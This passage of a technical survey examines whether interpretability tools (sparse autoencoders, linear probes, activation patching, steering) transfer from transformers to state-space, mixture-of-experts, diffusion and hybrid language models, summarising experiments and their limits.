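| Shifted test data | 8 datasets, for example in another language | SAE probe against logistic regression | SAE probe worse |

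The last two comparisons are direct because the validation data would have been misleading there. One case from the shifted datasets shows how SAE probes fail. A feature for mentions of living rooms detected the phrase in English text with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64. The feature wasn't active on the French phrase at all, so its label, though accurate for English, didn't describe the general concept.

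An earlier Anthropic report found a slight advantage for SAE probes, which Kantamneni and colleagues suggest may have been due to a weak baseline. On 60 of their datasets, an SAE probe that used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text beat the ordinary methods 19.6% of the time, but those methods used only the last token. When the baselines included a probe that used attention to combine all tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%.

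The results from Kantamneni and colleagues are strong evidence against using current SAEs as ready-made classifiers. They are weaker evidence about whether the features are real because, as the researchers point out, even a perfect list of the model's units might help a probe only a little.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in March 2025 that it would give basic research on SAEs lower priority, after linear probes had beaten SAE probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training data. The team kept SAEs as one tool among several, and in the same year Google published Gemma Scope 2, a new collection of SAEs for its open models.

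More abstract concepts are harder for both methods. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) looked for "answerability" in Gemma 2, meaning whether the model has what it needs to answer a question. It used one set of reading-comprehension questions both to select single SAE features and to train linear probes. On new questions from that set, the best features were about 80% accurate and the linear probes about 90%. The comparison favours the probes because they fit a weight for every dimension of the activation.

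On four other datasets, neither method won consistently. Both did well on equations with missing variables. On questions that required recognising a celebrity, the linear probe did badly and a few of the SAE features did well. On yes-or-no questions, the SAE features did badly. An earlier layer contained good features for three of the datasets, but the search on reading comprehension hadn't selected them, so they would be of little use to a practitioner who had only that data. Combining several features improved accuracy on the original questions but didn't beat the best single feature on the other datasets.

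### Benchmark scores and reproducibility

SAEBench (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs. It measures reconstruction as well as, for example, whether a single feature can predict a known concept, whether automatic descriptions predict when features are active, and whether ablating a few features makes a model forget one subject without affecting others. According to Martin-Linares and Ling, simple probes on raw activations often match or beat SAE features on SAEBench when labels are available. As dictionaries get larger, reconstruction keeps improving, but results on practical tasks level off or get worse.

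Good scores on these tests don't show that an SAE has found the model's units. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million activations from three language models. On several SAEBench tests, the SAEs trained on the least data scored nearly as well as those trained on the most, and they sometimes scored better on absorption and automatic descriptions. But for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million activations closely matched those learned from 500 million. With 50 million activations, 29% matched.

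Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same features as the data grow, provided that the best set of features is unique and that training finds it. The experiments with seeds suggest that at least one of these conditions fails in practice. Delisle and Tan cite Chanin (2026), who found that several measures used to benchmark SAEs are noisy or, when the true features are known, fail to track whether an SAE has recovered them.

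### Finding what nobody labelled

All these comparisons start from labelled concepts, where linear probes are strongest. Martin-Linares and Ling consider discovery without labels the clearest advantage of SAEs. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in their title, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*.

Kantamneni and colleagues provide some of the better evidence for this view. One of their datasets contained texts by people and by ChatGPT, and a feature that separated the two well turned out to respond mainly to full stops. They found that ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and people's more often in a space. A classifier could therefore do well on this dataset without learning anything about how ChatGPT writes.

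In another case, the activations of a feature that responds to ungrammatical sentences repeatedly failed to match the labels in CoLA, a well-known dataset of sentences marked as acceptable or not. Many of the mismatched sentences were in fact ungrammatical. When three language models labeled 1,000 of the sentences, their majority label differed from the dataset's in 25% of cases.

Kantamneni and colleagues later found both problems using logistic regression too, so an SAE wasn't strictly necessary. But they found them first with the SAE, which provides many separate features to inspect instead of a probe's one direction. On the mislabelled sentences, the single SAE feature also agreed with the corrected labels considerably more often than a logistic regression trained on the faulty labels did.

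Researchers can also use SAEs to look for differences between models. *BehaviorBox* (2025) trains one on vectors that combine a word's embedding in context with the probabilities that language models assign to the word. The aim is to find specific kinds of text that one model predicts better than another, without choosing those kinds in advance.

When researchers use SAEs for discovery, seed dependence matters more if the search finds nothing than if it succeeds. Once they have used a feature to find a faulty label or a suspicious pattern, they can check the finding without the SAE. But if an auditor searches an SAE's features for signs of deception and finds none, an SAE trained the same way with a different seed might have had a relevant feature.

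### Controls for an SAE result

In the random-network control, researchers train the same kind of SAE on a copy of the model with random weights. If that SAE's features get equally good descriptions, the descriptions are not evidence that the model learned anything. The copy should have the same architecture, because architecture affects how much of the text's structure reaches a given site before training. Researchers should compare how often features recur across seeds as well as their description scores.

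Any claim about particular features requires several SAEs trained with different seeds. Researchers need to check the reproducibility of those features individually, since the features ranked most important can be much less reproducible than the rest of the dictionary. Two features paired by an algorithm also need a minimum similarity to count as a match, because the encoder and decoder pairings can agree even when the similarity is low, as Ghosh and colleagues note. If individual features don't recur across seeds, researchers can still test whether the regions they cover do.

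An experiment that replaces activations with the SAE's output needs a reconstruction-only run, in which the researchers insert the reconstruction without changing any features. Any difference between this run and the original model is due to the SAE's error. Delisle and Tan measure a feature's importance against this run so that they don't count the error as an effect of the feature. They also show that the overall variance explained can't replace this run, because an SAE may explain over 99% of the variance and still miss a third of the variance outside one dominant direction.

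To test whether SAE features help with a task, researchers need to compare them with a plain probe trained on the same activations and labels and tuned with as much effort. A probe that sees only the last token is too weak a comparison for an SAE probe that uses the whole text. When an SAE has uncovered a new concept, researchers can label examples of it and train a probe on those to find out whether they still need the SAE to detect it.

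## What must hold for a technique to carry over

Saying that a technique "works" on a new model can mean four things. The weakest is that the procedure runs. Training an SAE on a transformer with random weights produces a dictionary, although the model has learned nothing. A stronger claim is that the results pass controls. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe predicted parts of speech from ELMo, a recurrent model, much better than it could memorise random tags. The claim may also be that the same findings recur. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) cites work that found features for the months arranged in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Finally, it can mean that researchers can reuse the trained tool. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers trained an SAE on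 the base version of GPT-4o and used it to analyse conversations with versions that had received further training.

The same findings can recur across models even if each model needs its own dictionary. A dictionary reused on a new model can also reconstruct that model's activations well even though some of the old feature labels are no longer accurate.

### Five premises

There is a simple argument for expecting all three techniques to work on a new architecture. The model still computes vectors, so researchers can still probe them, swap them and split them into features. But for the results to mean what they mean in a transformer, up to five things have to be true, depending on the technique:

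1. All the relevant information passes through a site that the researcher knows.
2. The model encodes it linearly there.
3. A direction means the same thing at every position and step, so researchers can pool activations for training.
4. The model processes a replaced activation as usual. The old information has no other route to the output, and the replacement doesn't change which components do the processing.
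5. There is a clear output to measure.

A researcher needs the first premise to conclude from a failed probe that the model lacks the information. The same goes for a patch with no effect or an SAE without a relevant feature. A successful probe doesn't need the premise, because it has found the information at one site. Even in an ordinary transformer, the residual stream vector at the last token doesn't contain everything, since later layers can fetch more from earlier positions through attention. Only the vectors at *all* positions after a given layer form a complete set. In a new architecture, a researcher may not know what the complete set is.

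Linear probes, SAEs and interventions on a single direction all depend on the second premise. Patching a whole activation doesn't, because it copies the information in whatever form the model uses. The known exceptions to the premise, such as days of the week on a circle, have a definite shape that a researcher can find. Barez and colleagues mention a more serious objection, which is that some features may not be stored as objects at all and may only emerge from the dynamics of a circuit. In that case no direction at any one site would represent them.

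The third premise matters for probes and SAEs trained on pooled activations, and for patches from one position or step to another. Suppose an activation is +1 at step 1 and −1 at step 2 when a property is present, and −1 and then +1 when it is absent. A separate probe for each step would detect the property perfectly, but a difference-of-means probe on the pooled data would find nothing, because the average activation is 0 in both cases. Transformers already break this premise at the few positions with massive activations.

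Patching, ablation and steering depend on the fourth premise, but a probe that only reads activations doesn't. GPT-2's backup heads show that the premise can fail even in an ordinary transformer. The problem is harder when a patch makes the model use different components later on. Barez and colleagues point out that it is then hard to separate the effect of the patched activation from the effect of the switch. Researchers could force the model to keep its original components, but they would then be measuring a computation it wouldn't normally perform.

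The fifth premise is necessary for patching and for measuring how much an SAE's reconstruction harms the model. Training a probe requires labels but no output. Even a clear output can be the wrong one to measure. According to Barez and colleagues, many studies use the predicted next token, such as "yes" or "no" after a malicious request, to represent the model's behaviour. A model could start with "no" and still help a few sentences later.

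### Where each design adds a risk

Among the newer designs, a mixture-of-experts model replaces the MLP in a layer with several smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. A diffusion language model produces text by filling in or revising many positions over a series of steps. A latent reasoning model carries out intermediate steps in vectors that it feeds back to itself, without writing them as text.

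The table lists the risks that follow from each design. A dash means no obvious risk beyond those of an ordinary transformer.

| Design | 1. Known site | 2. Linear code | 3. Same meaning everywhere | 4. Usual processing | 5. Clear output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-space model | A recurrent state also carries information | – | The state changes with every token | – | – |
| Mixture of experts | – | – | Different tokens go through different experts | A patch can change the choice of experts | – |
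| Diffusion language model | – | – | Early steps see much less of the text than late ones | The next step recomputes the replaced activation | Several tokens can change at once |
| Latent reasoning model | – | The output matrix need not read the latent vectors | Each latent vector may have a different job | – | Intermediate steps produce no text |
| Looped transformer | One layer number covers several passes | – | The same block handles early and late passes | In some designs the input enters again at each pass | – |

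These are predictions, not results. Training may lead a model to use the same directions at every step even though its design doesn't require it, or to develop non-linear codes where the table has a dash. Barez and colleagues raise the concerns about recurrent states, expert routing and diffusion outputs, but they note that researchers have adapted some techniques to state-space models with varying success.

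### Dictionaries reused after fine-tuning

It would be unfair to expect a technique to transfer better to a new architecture than to another transformer. Among transformers, the easiest case is transfer between a base model and the chat model made from it. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained separate SAEs on the base and chat versions of three models, at a middle layer of the residual stream. They then inserted each SAE into the chat model and measured the model's loss on ordinary text (lower is better).

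| Chat model | Loss without SAE | Loss with chat SAE | Loss with base SAE | Variance explained, chat SAE | Variance explained, base SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.80 | 69.2% | 60.9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 2.99 | 3.42 | 3.23 | 76.1% | 59.2% |
| Gemma 1 2B | 3.13 | 3.19 | 10.12 | 79.1% | below 0 |

For Mistral, the base model's SAE does almost as little damage as the chat model's own SAE. For Gemma, the base model's SAE reconstructions are worse than replacing every activation with the average. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to an unusually large difference between the weights of Gemma's base and chat versions. *Do sparse autoencoders (SAEs) transfer* also found that performance deteriorated markedly on Gemma 2B but was acceptable on Mistral 7B.

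The Qwen result shows why a low loss isn't enough. The base SAE reconstructs the activations less accurately than the chat SAE, yet the model predicts text better with the base SAE. One possible reason is that the base SAE makes the activations more like those of the base model, whose loss on this text was only 2.29. That would improve prediction but hide what fine-tuning had changed.

The values in the table exclude activations with extreme norms. These were less than 1% of activations and occurred mostly at the start of the text and at line breaks, where the third premise fails. When they were included, the base SAE explained only 32.2% of the variance in Mistral's chat model. Training it on another 5 million tokens raised this to 65.4%, close to the 69.4% explained by an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million. Kissane and colleagues did not check whether the retrained features were as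 easy to interpret.

Later Gemma models gave better results. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), inserting a base SAE raised the loss by 0.863 in the base version of Gemma 2 2B and by 0.886 in the chat version. *Gemma Scope* (2024) found that base SAEs did almost as well on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B as SAEs trained on that version. The paper suggests that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and adds some new ones that affect the next token less. *DLM-Scope* (2026) also reports successful reuse on a fine-tuned diffusion model, except at the deepest layer.

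*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses frozen SAEs to study what fine-tuning changes, and treats any change in their feature values as a genuine change in the model's representations. Since the SAEs are frozen, their feature values can change only if the model's activations do. But these values may misrepresent the change if the new activations are unlike the SAEs' training data. Comparing the SAEs' reconstruction error before and after fine-tuning would help reveal this problem.

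### Features matched between models

Different models have separate SAE dictionaries, so researchers have to work out which features correspond. Lan and colleagues ran the same text through two models and paired each SAE feature with the feature in the other model whose activity correlated with it most. They removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, shared no keyword among their top tokens, or included a partner matched to several features. This usually left about 20% of the pairs.

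They then compared the geometry of the remaining features in two ways. SVCCA finds combinations of dimensions in one model that correlate with combinations in the other, so it detects shared linear structure even if one space is a rotation of the other. RSA measures whether features that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other. Between middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, SVCCA gave 0.70 (0.009 for random pairs) and RSA gave 0.195 (0.0004 for random pairs). The features therefore share much of their linear structure, but the distances between them agree only weakly.

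Some groups of features matched better than others. For 24 features related to emotions in two small Pythia models, SVCCA was 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. For 21 features related to countries in Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, it was 0.39 compared with 0.17, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The high scores apply only to the minority of features that remained after filtering. The main comparisons also stayed within the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families, because the pairing required models that tokenize text the same way. However, an unmatched feature doesn't necessarily mean that the models differ, since two SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds also learn many different features.

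### Directions moved through a learned map

Two models can contain the same information along different directions. No operation in the residual stream gives its coordinate axes a special role, so rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's output unchanged. To reuse a direction, researchers first learn a map between the activations of models A and B on the same text:

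h_B ≈ M h_A + b

*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) tested such maps by starting a computation in one model and finishing it in another. Going from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium gave a loss of 3.08, about the same as the small model alone (3.07) and worse than the medium model alone (2.77). Going from Gemma 2 2B to 9B gave a loss of 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36).

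Whole SAEs transferred from smaller models to larger ones did better than random but clearly worse than SAEs trained on the larger model. A dictionary from Gemma 2 2B can cover at most 2,304 of the 3,584 dimensions in the 9B model, however good the map between the models is. Transferred SAEs were more useful as a starting point for further training. On Pythia, this reduced the computation needed to explain about 90% of the variance by 30–50%, even after counting the computation used to learn the map. In GPT-2, features that respond to sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while features for particular meanings tended to transfer either well or badly.

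Probes and steering vectors need different maps. A steering vector is a change in the activation, so M carries it from A to B. A probe reads an activation, so a probe from A needs B's activations translated back into A's format. If N is the matrix of the map from B to A, the two rules are

steering vector: v_B = M v_A

probe: w_B = Nᵀ w_A

where Nᵀ is N with its rows and columns exchanged. For example, suppose B stores A's activation (x, y) as (2x, y). Adding (1, 1) in A corresponds to adding (2, 1) in B. But a probe that computes x + y in A needs the weights (1/2, 1) in B. The same direction in A becomes two different directions in B.

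Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used these rules on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, which come from different families. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts, then used them to move truthfulness and sentiment directions between models. Probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes, so an AUROC of 0.90 counts as 85% when the target's own probe reaches 0.97. Steering vectors kept 44–93% of the effect of the target's own vectors, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases.

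The gap is less certain than it appears from these numbers. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. AUROC also compresses differences near its maximum, and the probes kept only 65–79% on a scale that corrects for this. The maps may have caused some of the loss in steering, since they explained 48–70% of the variance on neutral text but only 13–47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment.

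Even within one model, a good probe isn't necessarily a good steering vector. Steering along the direction that best separated true answers from false ones shifted the model's preference only 21–64% as much as steering along the difference of means, when both had the same side effect on unrelated text. So even if a probe works in a new model, an intervention along its direction may not.

Researchers have also moved steering vectors between models of different sizes. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025), vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 usually had similar effects in the 8B version. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also steered larger models with vectors from smaller ones. But when Chen and colleagues tried to make Gemma answer in another language, the moved vectors worked well for some languages and badly for others,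 and tended to work better for more common languages.

### Whether different networks converge

The most optimistic explanation for these results is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes it as the idea that models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world as they become more capable, even if they differ in architecture, training data or the kind of data they process. If that is right, architecture should matter less as models improve.

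Much of the evidence comes from scores for how similar two models' activations are. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that these scores can rise just because the networks are wider or deeper. When they corrected for this with a baseline made by shuffling the data, most of the convergence in measures of overall geometry disappeared. The models' activations still matched in which inputs were close neighbours, but not in the distances between them. For example, a text about tennis might be closest to one about badminton in both models, but at a different distance in each.

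SVCCA is one of the measures whose upward trend with model size largely disappeared. This doesn't invalidate the comparison by Lan and colleagues, because they used their own baseline of random pairs, but filtering the pairs may have raised their score. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) makes a stronger claim. It compares models using directions from the Jacobian lens and concludes that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation.

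Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, where models learn similar algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, where the representations themselves converge. They find more support for the weak version and describe the similarity results behind the strong version as fragile. Weak universality would be enough for findings to recur in a new architecture. Reusing a trained probe or dictionary requires something closer to strong universality, because the two models' activations have to match, at least after a linear map. Such a map may not exist even if the models agree on which inputs have similar representations. Researchers therefore have some reason to look for familiar algorithms in a new architecture, but they will probably need to train new probes and dictionaries to find them.

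## State-space and recurrent language models

A transformer generates each token using the keys and values it has stored for every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. Mamba and RWKV instead keep a state of fixed size and update it at every token. Hybrids combine the two designs to save memory. According to *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), the stored keys and values of Jamba-1.5, a hybrid, take up 9 GB for a text of about 256,000 tokens, compared with 80 GB for a comparable transformer.

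### A state of fixed size

A state-space layer computes

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ

where xₜ is the layer's input at token t and yₜ is its output. The state hₜ is separate from the residual stream, although earlier formulas used the letter h for that. Aₜ sets how much of the old state remains, Bₜ sets how the layer writes the new token into the state, and Cₜ sets what it reads out.

In Mamba, all three depend on the current token. The layer computes a number Δₜ from the token, keeps a share exp(ΔₜA) of the old state, and writes the new input with a weight proportional to Δₜ. For example, if the state is a single number and A = −1, a Δₜ of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old value and adds little from the new token. A Δₜ of 2 keeps only 14%, so the new token dominates. Mamba can therefore skip some tokens and let others overwrite the old state.

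Each Mamba layer projects the residual stream vector to a longer one. A short convolution then mixes in information from the few tokens just before the current one, and the recurrence adds information from further back. The layer multiplies the result by a gate computed from the current token, projects it back to the original length and adds it to the residual stream. This block replaces both attention and the MLP. Each RWKV layer has two parts, one that moves information between tokens and one that resembles an MLP.

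Both designs still have a residual stream between layers, so researchers can attach a probe, a lens or an SAE there as in a transformer. Information from earlier tokens, however, now arrives through the recurrent state. Writing out the recurrence shows how this compares with attention:

yₜ = CₜBₜxₜ + CₜAₜBₜ₋₁xₜ₋₁ + CₜAₜAₜ₋₁Bₜ₋₂xₜ₋₂ + …

*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) treats the factor that multiplies each input as an attention weight. These weights can be negative and need not add up to 1, because Mamba applies no softmax to them. Mamba also has about a thousand times as many matrices of these weights as a transformer, so inspecting them one by one, as researchers did with the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, is impractical.

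### Many facts in one state

In Mamba-2 and in version 5 of RWKV, the state is a matrix. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, describe Mamba-2's state as an associative memory. Each token stores a value under a key, and a later token retrieves values with a query. Leaving out the gradual decay, the reading is

(key₁·query)value₁ + (key₂·query)value₂ + (key₃·query)value₃ + …

The earlier triangle of three directions in two dimensions shows what can go wrong. Suppose the model has stored three facts, v₁, v₂ and v₃, under the keys f₁, f₂ and f₃. The query f₁ then returns v₁ − v₂/2 − v₃/2. No other query isolates v₁ better. To return v₁ alone, a query would have to be perpendicular to both f₂ and f₃, and in two dimensions only the zero vector is. A transformer avoids this problem by storing the three facts separately and using a softmax to concentrate on one.

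Real states are much larger, but long texts contain many facts, and recurrent models are weak at exact lookup. Barez and colleagues list superposition in recurrent states as an open question.

### Patching the question or the memory

In a recurrent model, patching the residual stream at the last token can change what the model retrieves, but it doesn't change what earlier tokens have already written into the states of later layers. Suppose the model has processed a sentence saying that Alice is in the garden, and a researcher applies this patch at the end of a question about her. If the later layers' states contain the answer and the patch has no effect, the researcher could wrongly conclude that the model no longer has the information.

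Patching the last token of a transformer also leaves the earlier keys and values in place, but each earlier token has its own entry, which researchers can replace separately. In a recurrent model, patching the residual stream at an earlier token changes what the model writes to its state at that token, and the change then spreads through every later state. In Mamba, the patch can also change Δ, and therefore how much information from before that token the state retains. In the one-number example, raising Δ from 0.01 to 2 would erase most of the old state, so the output would change even if the patched token contained nothing relevant.

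State patching replaces h itself with the state from another prompt. The current token still computes its query as usual but reads from a different memory. In the triangle, exchanging v₁ and v₂ in the state changes the reading for the query f₁ to v₂ − v₁/2 − v₃/2. The two prompts can differ in length because the state has a fixed size.

The disadvantage of a state patch is that it copies everything the layer has stored about the other prompt, so researchers need two prompts that differ in a single fact. They may also have to patch several layers together, because each recurrent layer has its own state.

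Probing the state is also difficult. *Lost in State Space* (2026) found that, in a 130-million-parameter version of Mamba, the first eight entries of the state differed only in the fourth decimal place across ten sentences on unrelated topics. Comparing such states by distance or angle would make the sentences look nearly identical. The information may still be present, since a probe can assign large weights to small differences, but the choice of scaling becomes important and the probe is more sensitive to noise.

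### Where Mamba recalls facts

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) was the first detailed patching study of Mamba. They compared Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size, on 400 facts. In a typical pair, the clean prompt was "Michael Jordan professionally played", and the corrupted prompt replaced "Michael Jordan" with "Pelé". They measured how much of the lost probability of "basketball" each patch restored.

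Restoring the residual stream worked in the same two places as in GPT models: at the last token of the subject's name in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in the later layers, with a sharp transition around layer 46. Reproducing the finding is a stronger form of transfer than being able to run the procedure.

Mamba's components matched those of transformers less closely. Its recurrent outputs had strong effects only at the end of the prompt, which resembles the role of attention in GPT models. But no component was important only at the end of the subject's name, as MLPs are in transformers. Both results come from restoring a component's output in ten neighbouring layers at once, which can exaggerate how concentrated an effect is, as Zhang and Nanda showed for GPT-2 XL. In a separate experiment, Sen Sharma and colleagues restored a single residual stream vector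 and blocked different paths through later layers. The final output projection had the largest role at both the end of the subject's name and the end of the prompt.

Sen Sharma and colleagues also edited facts with the method that Meng and colleagues developed for transformer MLPs. Mamba has no MLPs, so they tested the method on each of three weight matrices in the Mamba layer, using 2,000 facts. Editing any of the three worked over a range of early and middle layers, and editing the output projection gave the best results. The method therefore transfers to Mamba, although successful edits are weak evidence of where a fact is stored.

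A third test checked for linearity by replacing the rest of the model's computation with a single linear map, estimated from five examples for each type of fact, such as which sport a person plays. The map matched the model's answer more than half the time for 10 of 26 types in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. Linear methods thus work about equally well in both models, but poorly for most types of fact.

Researchers can block attention from one token to another in a transformer without changing anything else, but this technique carried over to Mamba only in a coarser form. Mamba's convolution and the non-linear function after it mix neighbouring tokens before they enter the state, which makes it difficult to remove one token's contribution to only one later token. Sen Sharma and colleagues instead replaced a token's input to the convolution and recurrence with an average, which hides the token from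 all later ones. Hiding the words that specify the relation, such as "professionally played", in early and middle layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to half. Hiding the subject in layers 43 to 48, where patching had shown information moving to the end of the prompt, also lowered this probability. But because hiding the subject also affects every token in between, they could not isolate the role of the last token.

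They patched the residual stream and the outputs of the recurrence, but not the state. Their results therefore show when the information about a subject is needed and when it reaches the answer, but reveal less about how Mamba stores it in the meantime. They speculate that reading text from left to right may itself cause the pattern, since a model can't recognise the subject before the end of its name.

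### Steering, lenses and false answers

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested three tools, including steering. To steer a model, they took the difference between its mean activations on answers that showed a behaviour and on answers that did not, then added it to the model's activations at different strengths. They compared Mamba 2.8b with BTLM-3b, a transformer trained on the same data, and RWKV-v5 7b with Llama-2-7b-chat.

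Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most about 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM. It had little or no effect on several behaviours, including sycophancy. RWKV responded more weakly than Llama but more consistently. Paulo and colleagues reported results from the best layer for each steering strength, so a user who had to choose a layer in advance would get smaller effects.

They also introduced state steering, which computes the same average difference from recurrent states and adds it to the state. In RWKV, adding this difference once, just before the answer, made the model tell a story about a dog in French, whereas ordinary steering adds its vector at every generated token. Using both kinds of steering together usually helped a little, but by less than the sum of their separate effects, as one would expect if changing the residual stream already alters the state.

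The tuned lens worked on Mamba and RWKV-v4. As in transformers, its predictions improved steadily with depth and were better than the logit lens's at every layer. The logit lens needs more care because Mamba uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn vectors back into token scores, so in the earliest layers the lens mostly returns the token the model has just read. The formula runs without error, but it would be wrong to read this output as an early prediction.

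To test probes, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. This is a useful control, because a probe that merely picked up the answer the model was about to give would do badly on Bob's questions. The table gives the AUROC of the difference-of-means probe on some of the eleven tasks.

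| Task | Mamba 2.8b | BTLM-3b (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Science questions | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Multiplication | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Subtraction | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Squaring | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Modular addition | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Average of all eleven | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The probes succeed and fail on much the same tasks in both models. Their accuracy is close to chance on squaring and modular addition in both, so the architecture probably doesn't limit them. These results show more than that the method runs, but they don't show whether a trained probe can be reused on another model, because Paulo and colleagues trained new probes for each one. The researchers also probed only the residual stream and left probing the state to future work.

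### Circuits and dictionaries

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied Mamba on the indirect-object task previously studied in GPT-2 small. Mamba can't reproduce the GPT-2 circuit part by part, because the circuit's Name Movers and S-Inhibition Heads are attention heads, which Mamba lacks. At most, Mamba could use the same algorithm, which detects the name that has occurred twice, suppresses it and outputs the other. Proving that it does would require the kind of tests that Wang and colleagues used on GPT-2.

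Wang and colleagues (2024, a different Wang) compared Mamba with a transformer by matching SAE features and circuits. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as having uncovered circuits that the two architectures share. The feature overlap between a Mamba SAE and a transformer SAE should be compared with the overlap between two SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds, which share only some of their features. If the two overlaps were similar, the difference in architecture might account for almost none of the mismatch between the Mamba and transformer features.

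Mohan and colleagues searched Mamba for directions that limit its performance. They selected those whose values varied most across texts and whose removal hurt predictions, then multiplied them by 5 or 2 while the model ran. Across seven models and six benchmarks, this improved performance by 8.27% on average without tuning for each task. The gain suggests that the scale of these activations matters. It is much weaker evidence for a narrow bottleneck, because in the 130-million-parameter Mamba they selected 668 of 768 candidates (87%), and amplifying that many is closer to scaling up a whole layer than to finding a few important directions.

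A modified Mamba, retrained to confirm the bottleneck diagnosis, did better on long texts. But the modifications changed its state updates, gates, residual connections and several other things together, so the improvement can't be attributed to fixing the bottleneck.

Their "SAE" compresses 768 numbers into 230, whereas an ordinary SAE expands its input into a large dictionary of features, so their results also don't test SAEs in the usual sense. The same name can refer to different tools, which is easy to miss when comparing architectures.

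### What attention and recurrence do in hybrids

In a hybrid model, information about earlier text can travel through the stored keys and values, the recurrent states, or both. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) separated these two routes in Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B. They let each model read a context, erased either the keys and values or the recurrent states, and then asked a question.

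With only the attention memory, the models kept 64–98% of their accuracy at looking up items from a dictionary or list, but with only the recurrent states, accuracy fell to zero, even for short lists. Instructions about how to answer showed the opposite pattern. After "Answer only in French", a model with only the recurrent states usually still answered in French, with 70–80% of the full model's accuracy. With only the attention memory, it answered in English about 99% of the time, although it could still name French as the requested language.

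Erasing a memory puts the model in an unnatural condition, which could explain part of the loss. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the attention memory from one context with the recurrent states from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer gave the fact from the first context in the language requested in the second. This is strong evidence that the attention memory carried the fact and the recurrent states carried the language instruction, because both memories came from ordinary text and each predicted a different, specific part of the answer. Patching only the attention memory would have missed the language instruction.

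The recurrent states also kept the gist of what the model had read. After a list that included "bed", "pillow" and "dream" but not "sleep", models with only these states often answered that "sleep" was on it. With the attention memory, they correctly answered that it was not.

Recurrent layers also contribute to retrieval in hybrid models, by supplying the query that attention uses to find the value. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave hybrids a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, which has three recurrent layers for each attention layer, the lookup first appears at attention layer 19. They ran the model on a second prompt, with the same dictionary but a question about a different key, and transplanted the last-token output of the three recurrent layers just before layer 19 into the original run. The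 model then gave the value of that different key in 99% of cases. Transplanting any other recurrent block had no effect.

Ablating the same block would not have revealed this. With the block removed, layer 19's attention to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, yet the model answered every question correctly because later attention layers compensated, the same kind of self-repair seen in GPT-2 small. In two smaller hybrids with less redundancy, removing the corresponding block cut accuracy to 13% and 0%.

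Zeng and colleagues also replaced the query-building layers in Granite-4.0-H, which use Mamba-2, with those of Qwen3.5-9B, which use a different recurrence called Gated DeltaNet. This restored accuracy to 92–94% without updating either model's weights, which is good evidence that the two models' layers do the same job in this task. It doesn't show that a probe or an SAE trained on one model would work on the other, since a tool that reads activations may depend on details that aren't necessary for the lookup.

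### Reading a fact from the state

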